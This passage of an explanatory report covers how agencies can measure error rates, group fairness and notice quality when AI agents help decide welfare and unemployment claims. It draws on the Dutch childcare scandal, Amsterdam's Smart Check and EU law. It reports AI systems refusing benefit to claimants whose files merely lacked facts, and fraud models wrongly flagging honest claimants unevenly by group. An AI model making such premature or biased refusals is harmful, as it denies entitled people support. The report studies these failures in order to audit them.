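Here p is the error rate the agency expects, m is the margin of error it will accept, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. For an expected error rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,825 cases. At two hours each, reviewing them would take two officials a year. A margin of two points needs only about 456 cases. The required sample hardly depends on the size of the caseload, so 1,825 cases work about as well for a state with a million claims as for one with 100,000.

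The federal audit of unemployment decisions covers 60 to 100 cases per state each quarter. With 100 cases and a 5% error rate, the margin of error is more than four points, so a state's error rate could nearly double without auditors being able to detect it. Pooling four quarters reduces the margin to about two points. Audits of this size can detect a failure as large as MiDAS, but not a slow decline in accuracy after an agency hands part of the work to an AI agent.

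The sample also has to contain enough of each kind of decision. If an agency drew 1,825 cases at random from the 100,000 claims in the fraud example, it would get only about 107 flagged claims. It would do better to sample refusals, grants and fraud findings separately and weight each group's error rate by its share of the caseload. Suppose an office refuses 20% of claims, and its auditors find that 12% of refusals and 2% of grants are wrong. The overall error rate is (0.20 × 12%) + (0.80 × 2%) = 4%, and the agency also knows that a refusal is six times as likely to be wrong as a grant.

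The official who decides a sampled case again should not see the original outcome or the agent's recommendation, since people who have seen an answer tend to find reasons for it. But an official who rereads an incomplete file will probably repeat the original mistake. In 15% of the Michigan reversals with staff involvement, the agency changed its decision only after it had contacted the claimant and learned something new. Auditors therefore need to phone the people concerned for part of the sample.

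Careful officials will also disagree on some questions, such as whether a pay cut is "unreasonable". The agency can measure how often by having two blind reviewers decide the same few hundred files. Suppose they differ on 8% of files, and the agent differs from either of them on 9%. Most of the agent's apparent errors may then be ordinary differences of judgement. The agency also needs to compare the agent's error rate with that of human officials. Magesh and colleagues cite estimated error rates of 20% to 40% in the US Department of Labor's workers' compensation system, where an agent that got 10% of cases wrong would be an improvement.

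### Running the same case twice

An agency can learn something about errors without knowing the right answers. A language model may give different outputs for the same input, so testers can run each case several times and count how often the outcome changes. They can also reword the claim, reorder the facts or add a legally irrelevant detail. A claimant who writes "they cut my money so I left" should get the same result as one who writes "I resigned following a reduction in pay".

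Running each claim through the agent twice gives a minimum for its error rate. Suppose testers do this with 500 claims, and on 40 of them (8%) the agent grants benefit in one run and refuses it in the other. If each claim has one right answer, one of the two decisions on each of those 40 claims must be wrong. The agent's average error rate across the two runs is therefore at least half of 8%, or 4%. The true rate could be much higher, because the agent may also give the same wrong answer both times.

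Consistent decisions are not necessarily good ones. MiDAS applied the same rules to everyone, so it would have passed a repeat test perfectly. In Colorado, Magesh and colleagues gave some adjudicators an AI tool that drafted questions for claimants and employers, and compared them with adjudicators who worked without it. The tool may have made adjudicators work more alike, but it did not improve the quality of their fact-finding.

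### Is quality control part of due process?

Jerry Mashaw, an American legal scholar, argued in the 1970s that claimants' constitutional right to due process should include a right to an agency that regularly examines a sample of its decisions and acts on the results. Courts had mostly tried to protect claimants by giving them a right to a hearing. But a hearing corrects a mistake only for a person who asks for one, and in mass adjudication most people do not. Many errors also have causes that no single hearing will reveal, such as unclear instructions, poor training or pressure to close files. Managers can find these causes only by regularly checking a sample of decisions.

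The US Supreme Court's due process test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) gives the argument some support. Judges must weigh the interests of the individual and the government, along with the "risk of erroneous deprivation", the chance that the procedure will wrongly take something away. That risk is an error rate, so judges need an estimate to weigh it. Ho and colleagues base their legal case for evaluating AI on the same reasoning, arguing that an agency that replaces officials with software needs to know which makes more mistakes.

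One objection is that an average accuracy rate does nothing for the individual. A person whom the agency has wrongly called a fraudster gains little from hearing that 96% of its decisions are correct, and still needs a way to be heard. Citron (2008) allows for this in *Technological Due Process*, arguing that automation weakens the traditional safeguards and that careful quality control can make up for part of the loss.

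Another objection is that agencies may do quality control badly. There is unusually good evidence on this from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears disputes over veterans' benefits. For nearly fifteen years, the Board randomly picked 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by a team of full-time lawyers. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and to reduce the number of decisions that a higher court overturned. Because the selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been otherwise alike, so any later difference between them would be the effect of the review.

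*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the two groups using records of nearly 600,000 cases. Review made no appreciable difference to how often veterans appealed or how often they won. The researchers attributed this to the accuracy score, because every error that reviewers recorded lowered the figure by which the Board judged itself. David Ames, a former chief of the review office, called the result "an essentially arbitrary number" that hid quality problems, according to Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* (2019). The Board kept using the score. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by the same research team, notes that the Board raised its output by 62% between 2017 and 2018, to 85,288 decisions, and still reported 94% accuracy.

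The experiment is strong evidence against one design. The Board's reviewers read a finished draft and looked for legal errors in it, which is a weaker check than deciding the case again without seeing the draft. Their corrections alone also could not have lowered the error rate much. If 20% of drafts contain an error, and reviewers correct every error in the 8% they examine, the overall rate falls only to 18.4%. Mashaw's argument relies on managers using the sample to change training and instructions for everyone, but the Board used it largely to produce a score. An agency that audits an AI agent could make the same mistake, particularly if the team that bought the agent also decides what counts as an error.

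### Decisions made too soon

An agency can measure premature decisions with a test like the one Afane and colleagues built with Colorado's labour department. It has 250 questions on the state's unemployment law. In 56% of them, the researchers deliberately left out one to four facts that the law requires, so the right answer is that nobody can decide the claim yet. Four AI systems got only 15% of these questions right.

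The systems handled complete cases well. Cases with a single missing fact were the hardest, and two systems spotted only 7% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused benefit in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a fact that would disqualify the claimant. An agency using it this way would have made premature decisions, mostly refusals.

The researchers gave the models fuller instructions to check every legal requirement and to answer "inconclusive" if something was missing. With these instructions, GPT 5.2's score rose from 0.30 to 0.90 on incomplete cases but fell from 0.85 to 0.68 on complete ones. Claimants with complete cases can then face another round of needless questions and a longer wait.

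The checklist method that reached 89%, called SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), splits the work into steps:

1. The system retrieves every passage of law and guidance that bears on the claim, in the original wording, and draws no conclusions.
2. One AI agent turns the passages into a checklist of requirements, without looking at whether the claim meets them.
3. Another agent compares the checklist with the facts. It marks a requirement as satisfied only if it can quote the supporting words, and marks the rest as unaddressed. It then judges which gaps could change the outcome.
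4. A supervising agent goes over both sets of results and can overturn them.
5. If no critical gap remains, the system decides. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists the facts that someone still has to find.

The agents accept what the claimant and employer state unless the two contradict each other, and they treat a contradiction as a gap. Unlike MiDAS, they may not infer anything from silence. SPEC did equally well on complete and incomplete cases, although the model it ran on, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 8% on incomplete cases by itself. The supervisor mattered most. When the researchers merged it with the agent that checks the facts, the score on incomplete cases fell to 70%.

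The overall scores depend on the share of test cases that lack a fact. That share is 56% in the test, but real Colorado adjudicators asked for more information in 87% of claims. The last column below shows each system's score recalculated at 87%.

| System | Complete cases | Incomplete cases | Overall, as tested | Overall, if 87% are incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 42% | 18% |
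| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 48% | 25% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 54% | 37% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | 44% | 19% |
| GPT 5.2 with fuller instructions | 68% | 90% | 80% | 87% |
| SPEC | 89% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

Afane and colleagues suggest that SPEC's advantage would probably be greater in real casework. That holds against the four systems with simple instructions, but against GPT 5.2 with fuller instructions, the lead shrinks from nine points to two, and SPEC costs more to run. SPEC's remaining advantage is that it does not delay claims that are ready to decide.

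The test is also tidier than real files because the researchers removed facts from complete cases. Real claimants give vague answers, and people may disagree about whether a fact matters. The results cover only one state and one benefit.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models than those in the test, but greater ability may not solve the problem. Afane and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models were no better at declining to answer, and extra training in reasoning made them worse. They have published the 250 questions, so an agency can run them on the model it intends to buy. It would need to use its own staff guidance, because Colorado's is confidential. It should also write some new questions from its own closed files, with a fact removed from each, because the published ones may have been in a newer model's training data.

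## Measuring equal treatment between groups

An agency has to calculate its error rates separately for each group of claimants, such as men and women or citizens and non-citizens, to find out whether one group bears most of its errors. Four rates cover most of what can go wrong. Fraud checks, where a system flags some claims and officials investigate them, are the easiest way to explain these rates.

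- The selection rate is the share of a group that the system flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of a group's honest people whom it flags.
- The false-negative rate is the share of a group's fraud that it misses.
- Precision is the share of a group's flags that turn out to be right.

The same rates apply to ordinary benefit decisions, where the false-positive rate becomes the share of entitled people whom the agency refuses.

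### Why the rates cannot all be equal

Suppose an agency uses the same software to flag fraud in two groups of 1,000 claimants. Fraud is twice as common in group B as in group A. In both groups, half of the flags are correct, and the software misses 40% of the fraud.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Fraud caught | 60 | 120 |
| Honest people flagged | 60 | 120 |
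| Selection rate | 12% | 24% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False-negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 60 of 900 = 6.7% | 120 of 800 = 15% |

An honest person in group B is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as an honest person in group A. Yet a flag is equally reliable in both groups, and fraudsters in both have the same chance of getting away with it. The gap comes from arithmetic:

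false-positive rate = fraud rate ÷ (1 − fraud rate) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × share of fraud caught

If the last two factors are the same for both groups, the false-positive rate depends only on the fraud rate.

The agency can close this gap only by opening another. To lower the share of honest people flagged in group B to 6.7%, it may flag only 53 of them. If half of its flags are still to be right, it can then catch only 53 of the 200 frauds, missing 73% of them, against 40% in group A. If it managed to still catch 120, 69% of its flags in group B would be right, so a flag there would be stronger evidence of fraud than in group A, where half are right. It could also flag more honest people in group A until the rates match, but that would help nobody. Precision and the two error rates can all match only if both groups have the same fraud rate or the software makes no mistakes.

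An agency has to choose which rate to equalize between groups, and the choice is political. Equal false-positive rates protect honest people from extra suspicion because of the group they belong to. Equal precision lets investigators give every flag the same weight. A scorecard can report all four rates, but the agency should decide before launch which gap it will limit, so that it can't later pick whichever rate looks fair.

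### The fraud rates are themselves in doubt

The example assumed that the fraud rates of 10% and 20% were known. In practice, an agency knows only about the fraud it has found, which depends on where it looked.

Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups of 1,000 commit fraud. The agency investigates 500 people from the first group and 100 from the second, and finds 50 frauds in the first and 10 in the second. Its records show five times as much fraud in the first group. A model that learns from these records will send more investigators to that group, and they will find more fraud there.

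If the agency picked people at random within each group, it could correct the figures by dividing by the number investigated, which gives 10% in both groups. But agencies usually investigate people who look suspicious, and officials may need less evidence to suspect a foreigner. The only good remedy is to investigate a random sample of all claims and estimate each group's fraud rate from that sample alone. This costs money and puts some honest people through a check, so agencies have an incentive to skip it.

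### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of childcare for working parents, and the tax office runs the scheme for about 583,000 households. The office pays in advance and checks later, so a parent who turns out not to qualify must repay money the family has already spent.

The law made those debts very large. Parents have to pay a share of their childcare costs, and for years the tax office read the law to mean that anyone who had not paid the full share, or had made a small mistake such as leaving out a signature, had to repay the whole benefit. If a family received €10,000 and failed to pay €200 of its own share, it owed €10,000. The law had no hardship clause. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld this reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the tax office could weigh each case individually.

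Politicians also wanted results on fraud. In 2013 the press reported that a gang had used Bulgarian migrants to collect Dutch benefits, and the government set up a team to pursue organised abuse, mainly through childminding agencies. The team often treated all of an agency's clients as suspects, on an untested assumption that 80% were guilty. In April 2014 the tax office classified 317 clients of one Eindhoven agency as fraudsters, although visits to sixteen of its childminders had produced no evidence. Almost all of the 317 had dual nationality.

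DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that the tax office stopped all of one mother's benefits and demanded €1,500 a month, more than she earned. Her penalties rose from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took her two daughters into care. In all, courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though that figure does not show how many would have stayed at home without the debts.

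Counts of the wrongly accused parents range from about 26,000 to nearly 35,000. The higher figure comes from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which also reports that most of these parents were migrants or the children of migrants.

#### The risk model

*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the most detailed account of the software. From 2013 the tax office used a model that learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model scored each new application between 0 and 1 by comparing it with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery. Each month staff checked the hundred highest-scoring applications by hand, but they could not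 see why the model had picked them. A check usually meant a request for documents and could delay the payment.

The model predicted incorrect applications, not fraud, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. According to the director of the benefits department, not being Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high score on its own. The tax office dropped the indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors, a change the office attributed to better public information and an improved application form. This suggests that the indicator had partly picked up honest mistakes by people who found the form difficult.

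Nationality matters for childcare benefit only because foreign applicants must live in the country lawfully, but the model did not use residence status. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the nationality indicator was unlawful and discriminatory because the tax office could have used less intrusive data. It reached the same conclusion about the use of nationality in searches for organised fraud, where staff had requested lists of applicants by nationality. It also found that the tax office had no lawful reason to keep the second nationalities of Dutch citizens.

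The scorecards that the authority obtained show that the model counted Dutch citizens with a second passport simply as Dutch, so it did not penalise dual nationality, contrary to many accounts. Staff did look up second nationalities when they investigated childminding agencies. The tax office told the authority in 2017 that it held no such data and did not select on nationality, and it corrected this only in 2019.

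#### Algorithm, law and practice

The model cannot explain most of the harm, although Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) puts it at the centre of the scandal and describes a "discriminatory loop". The model's design supports the charge of discrimination, and a system that learns from its own checks can reinforce a bias. But at a hundred applications a month, the model would have picked about 6,000 in five years, far fewer than the number of parents accused. (The tax office also said that in principle it checked every application scoring above 0.8, so the true number may be higher.) Some accusations date from before 2013, when there was no model. The fraud team rarely asked for risk scores, and the tax office said it used them only to add information about suspects it already had.

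The repayment rule probably did more damage than the software. If the tax office had asked families to repay only what they had wrongly received, a biased model would still have caused unfair delays and demands for paperwork, but not debts of tens of thousands of euros. Removing the nationality indicator from the model would not have helped the 317 parents in Eindhoven.

Parliament's inquiries also blamed institutions more than software. The December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, found breaches of the fundamental principles of the rule of law and criticised the tax office, the cabinet, the Council of State and parliament itself. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The report of a broader inquiry into anti-fraud policy followed in February 2024. Its main conclusion was that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens, according to the Dutch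 House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*. The committee warned that the same thing could happen again, as DutchNews reported in *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

The data protection authority also fined the tax office €2.7 million in December 2021 over its use of second nationalities, according to DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021). In April 2022 it imposed a record fine of €3.7 million over a fraud blacklist of 270,000 people. The authority's chairman said the tax office had often wrongly labelled people as fraudsters for more than six years, as AP reported in *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022).

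### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew this history when it began work in 2019 on Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found nothing wrong, and officials wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors. The city excluded nationality, gender and age, along with proxies such as postcodes. The model used fifteen other characteristics, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses, and the city could see how each one affected the score. Staff still made every decision about benefits.

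The city shared the model and its test results with Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigates welfare algorithms. These figures are for the original version. The false-negative rates can be calculated from the other numbers.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False-negative rate | 55.6% | 40.8% |
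| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Judged by precision, the model was slightly unfair to Dutch applicants, because a larger share of its flags on them was wrong. By every other measure in the table, it was harsher on non-Dutch applicants, although its inputs did not include nationality. The city used the measure in the last row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

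The figures also imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants deserved an investigation. These rates are implausibly high for ordinary applicants, since caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of them. The city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which covered only people already under suspicion. The city also admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation.

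#### The bias tests

In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications and had investigators check the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. They were biased too, but in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

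To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, giving more weight to past cases involving Western nationals who had deserved an investigation and non-Western nationals who had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link between nationality and error that the model had learned, and most of the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants disappeared.

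Other gaps grew after the correction, as expected from the arithmetic. Lighthouse Reports found that the difference in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened substantially. Parents who cared for children full time had already been more likely to be wrongly flagged, and the correction made that worse. The city had not tested whether the model was biased against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could look fair to migrants in general and still be unfair to migrant women.

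#### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications over a few months. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

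Over half of the training cases had deserved an investigation, so a cut-off that worked on those cases was too low for ordinary applicants. This plausibly explains the extra flags, and raising the cut-off would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and part of it may be chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 13.5% of the men and 16.5% of the women. Women would be wrongly flagged 22% more often than men, but with groups of this size, the margin of error on that gap of 3 percentage points is about 3.5 points.

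The project team wanted another twelve months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later explained that it would have been hard to justify a model that had shown such bias. By the time the pilot ended, the city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. In March 2022, the council of benefit recipients and advocates that the city consulted had asked the city to drop the idea, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

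Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured and done nothing about. The complaint is fair, since by mid-2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. But bias was not the only reason to stop using the model, which had also failed at its main purpose of sparing people needless investigations. The city's public entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness* in the Algorithm Register, marks the model as out of use but still lists more equal treatment and better accuracy than staff among its advantages. Those claims come from tests done before the pilot.

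### Universal Credit in Britain

Amsterdam's openness is unusual. In October 2026 a British member of Parliament asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) how many claims its AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals it had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic, such as sex, race or disability. The department replied that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). It gave no rates for any group but mentioned a target of saving £14.6 billion through fraud, error and debt work by 2030–31.

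Four weeks later, news came of a limited live test of a model that picks claims for review in Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that staff will make all the decisions and that critics worry about bias, transparency and stress for claimants. The reviews check whether a claimant receives the right amount, and the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* says they can uncover underpayment as well as overpayment or fraud. The department would probably reconcile the two statements by pointing out that a review is not formally a fraud investigation.

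A claimant whom the model picks has to answer questions and produce documents even if a person makes the final decision, so the selection rate and the false-positive rate for each group still need to be public to measure equal treatment. The department could calculate them because it already runs these reviews on a large scale. It could review a few thousand randomly chosen claims alongside the model's picks to learn how common errors are in each group.

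Two practical problems remain for any agency. Small groups need their own samples, just as refusals and fraud findings do, because a random audit of 1,825 cases includes only about 91 people from a group that makes up 5% of claimants. The agency also has to know who belongs to which group, and it may have no legal right to keep that information, as the Dutch tax office learned. Amsterdam found one way around this by running the tests on its own computers and giving Lighthouse Reports only the totals for each group.

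### Changing only the name

An agency can also test an AI agent directly by copying a closed file, changing only the claimant's name, and running the agent on both versions. Because the facts are the same in both, the agency does not need to know each group's true fraud rate, and the conflict between the rates does not arise. If the agent treats the two versions differently, only the name or chance can explain it.

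A model's answers can vary by chance, so one different answer after a name is changed does not prove unequal treatment. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had language models compare pairs of real households that had asked for homelessness services in St. Louis, then used the answers to rank the households by need. The rankings differed greatly between runs of the same model, between models, and from the official vulnerability scores. The models were also worse than those scores at predicting whom caseworkers had actually helped, though the scores did not predict this well either. The study did not test name changes. To keep the files confidential, the researchers used only models that ran on their own machines, so the strongest commercial models may be more consistent.

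Testers have to look at which way the answers change. Suppose they run 1,000 pairs of files, one copy with a common Dutch name and one with a common Turkish name, and the outcome differs in 60 pairs. If the name has no effect, about half of these should go against each name. Suppose instead that the agent refuses only the Turkish-named copy in 42 pairs and only the Dutch-named copy in 18. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The agent refuses Turkish-named claimants 2.4 percentage points more often, which is 2,400 extra refusals in every 100,000 such claims. With only 200 pairs, the same pattern might be 8 against 4, which is too few to show whether the name matters.

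Language and writing style are harder to vary than names, because translating or rewriting a text can add or remove facts. Someone who knows the benefit rules needs to read both versions and confirm that they support the same decision. The tests are still worthwhile, because many claimants write in a second language or have little schooling. Pokharel and colleagues cite earlier work in which minor edits to a model's input drastically changed its assessment of clinical risk.

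Testers should also compare how many questions the agent asks, which documents it demands and how long it takes to settle the claim. An agent that grants both copies of a claim but asks one claimant for three more payslips has treated them unequally, and testers who compare only the decisions would miss this.

A paired test, which changes one field and compares the scores, would have exposed the nationality indicator in the Dutch childcare model. It cannot detect a rule that applies equally to everyone but burdens some people more. For example, Smart Check counted registered addresses, and changing a person's name would not have changed that count, even if migrants move more often. The test would also have missed the problem with requiring parents to repay everything, because that rule applied regardless of name. To find such problems, an agency needs the group rates from real cases.

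## Measuring notice, reasons and a fair hearing

A refusal can be unfair to the person who gets it even if it is correct and no more likely for one group than for another. A worker who quit after a pay cut may learn only that the claim failed, and not that the employer gave the agency a different account. Administrative law in most countries gives the worker a right to notice, reasons and a chance to answer. Courts enforce these rights one lawsuit at a time, often years later. To include them on a scorecard, an agency has to turn each right into something it can count.

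### Two American cases about stopping benefits

American law on this goes back to *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City could stop a family's welfare payments after seven days' notice. The family could object in writing beforehand, but got a hearing in person only after the payments stopped. The Supreme Court ruled that the hearing had to come first, since a family with no other income may have nothing to live on while it argues its case. The Court also required the city to give its reasons in good time and let the family speak, bring evidence, question opposing witnesses and use a lawyer if it had one. An impartial official then had to decide on the evidence from the hearing alone and explain the decision.

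The Court required less in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), ruling that officials could stop George Eldridge's disability benefits without holding a hearing first. They had sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a consultant, written to him that his disability seemed to have ended, and given him time to reply. The Court applied a test that judges still use, weighing his interest, the risk of error, how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost.

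Eldridge's payments did not depend on financial need, so the Court thought he could wait for a hearing more easily than a welfare family could. It also expected fewer mistakes because his case rested on medical reports rather than on whose account to believe. By that reasoning, the pay cut claim is closer to *Goldberg*, since much depends on whether the official believes the worker or the employer.

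The judges in *Mathews* found the error figures hard to use. The reversal rate was 58.6% for one group of appealed decisions but 3.3% overall. They remarked that bare statistics rarely show whether a procedure is fair, which is a reasonable warning for anyone building a scorecard.

### When a safeguard becomes cheap

The *Mathews* test works roughly like a formula:

value of a safeguard per case = fall in the share of wrong refusals × average loss from a wrong refusal

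If a safeguard's value exceeds its cost, the case for requiring it is strong. Suppose 12 of every 100 people an office is about to refuse are in fact entitled, and each would lose $3,000.

| Safeguard | Wrong refusals per 100 | Value per case | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official phones the claimant first | 12 → 8 | $120 | $150 |
| An agent asks the same questions | 12 → 8 | $120 | $5 |
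| A full hearing, with no agent | 12 → 4 | $240 | $200 |
| A full hearing after the agent's questions | 8 → 4 | $120 | $200 |

If an AI agent cut the cost of a phone call from $150 to $5 and the call did the same good, an agency would struggle to defend skipping it, and what had been an optional courtesy could become something close to a legal duty.

The rows on hearings show that a hearing is worth its cost without the agent, but not once the agent has asked its questions. Skipping the hearing then leaves claimants with eight wrong refusals in every hundred instead of four. An agency could use the cheap safeguard to justify not providing the expensive and better one. Claimants' lawyers would answer that the Supreme Court never reduced the test to dollars, and that $3,000 is a poor measure of the loss when someone is evicted. They could also ask how the agency knows that its agent prevents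 four wrong refusals in a hundred, which few agencies could answer.

### What courts have done about automated decisions

In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services stopped relying on nurses' judgement to set home-care hours for disabled people. Instead, nurses filled in a long questionnaire, and an algorithm sorted each person into a tier with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32. Litigation exposed errors in the software, including one in how it handled cerebral palsy.

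In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the cuts. The next year the trial judge barred the department from using the algorithm because it had not given the public proper notice before adopting the change. That narrow ruling left open how good an individual letter has to be. The state brought in a different assessment tool in 2019.

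*K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned a formula Idaho used to set yearly care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When Idaho cut budgets in 2011, its letters did not explain why, and it refused to release the formula, calling it a trade secret. The court made the state hand it over. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that protected people's budgets until the state sent proper notices.

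In 2016 the trial judge found the formula so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of care. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, whose lawyers brought the case, the state had discarded about two-thirds of its records as faulty and built the formula from the rest. The judge ordered the state to test the tool regularly, explain its decisions, and ensure that people who could not manage an appeal had someone to help them. This is probably the most useful American ruling for a scorecard, because it makes regular accuracy testing part of due process.

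The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined records on work, tax, housing, debts and benefits to identify possible fraudsters. Officials did not routinely tell people that SyRI had flagged them. The state kept the risk model secret, even from the court, because it feared that fraudsters would adapt. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck SyRI down under the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act* (Kastanas and Pavlidis, 2025) summarises the grounds as insufficient transparency and a lack of safeguards. Nobody had to prove that any flag was wrong. The court did not make the state publish the model, but it left the law behind SyRI without effect, and the government did not appeal.

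### Credit scores and the GDPR

Two rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on private credit checks matter for public casework because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) binds most public agencies too. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a loan applicant, OQ, whom a lender turned down after a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked how SCHUFA had worked out the score and got only general information. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision, but the Court held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* stresses the judges' observation that a low score led the lender to refuse "in almost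 all cases". The ruling did not get OQ a loan. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to a court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allows such scoring.

In casework, the ruling's effect depends on how officials treat an agent's recommendations. If an agent only recommends refusals but officials follow nearly all of them, the recommendation may itself count as the decision. The claimant could then demand that a person look at the case. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information drew much the same lesson for AI generally in *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), warning that automated results must not play the decisive role.

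In the later case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that her credit score was good. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the check. CK sought to have that decision enforced in another court, which asked the CJEU what the company had to tell her.

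According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's summary of its judgment, the company has to describe the procedure it actually applied so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The Court suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrets has to show them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Idaho's defence would be weak under that rule.

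### The EU's right to an explanation

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act also gives people the right to ask whoever uses a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those that judge eligibility for public benefits, but not those that handle ordinary building permits.

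Article 86 covers decisions that an official bases on the system's output, so in that respect it goes further than the GDPR. But it applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right. Partly for that reason, a contributor to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects it to have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation, falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Digital Omnibus amendments, published in July 2026, did not move that date. But the same amendments delay the rules that define high-risk systems in areas such as benefits until 2 December 2027. Until then no system counts as high-risk, so the right has nothing to apply to. The European Commission gave member states this reading while the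 change was still a proposal, in a presentation circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025).

Many people will wait longer, because the Act covers systems already in service on that date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that launches a benefits agent in November 2027 and leaves the design alone may therefore have until August 2030. It is unclear whether switching to a newer language model would count as a significant change.

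French law is already stricter. Kastanas and Pavlidis report that French authorities must tell people how much an algorithm contributed to a decision and which data and parameters it used, even if the algorithm only assisted an official.

A right that people have to request is also hard to measure. If an agency refuses 100,000 people and 300 ask for an explanation, you can't judge how it treated the other 99,700 from its replies, even if they are all excellent. It is better to measure the notice that everyone receives.

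### Does the notice give the rule and the fact?

Suppose the worker with the pay cut gets a letter whose only stated reason is that the worker left the job without good cause. That gives the worker nothing specific to dispute. A better letter would name the rule on pay cuts, explain that a worker who accepts the lower rate loses benefit, and state that the agency relied on the employer's statement that the worker accepted it on 28 April. The worker would then know that an email objecting to the cut could win the case.

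share of adequate notices = refusal letters that name the rule and the decisive fact ÷ refusal letters checked

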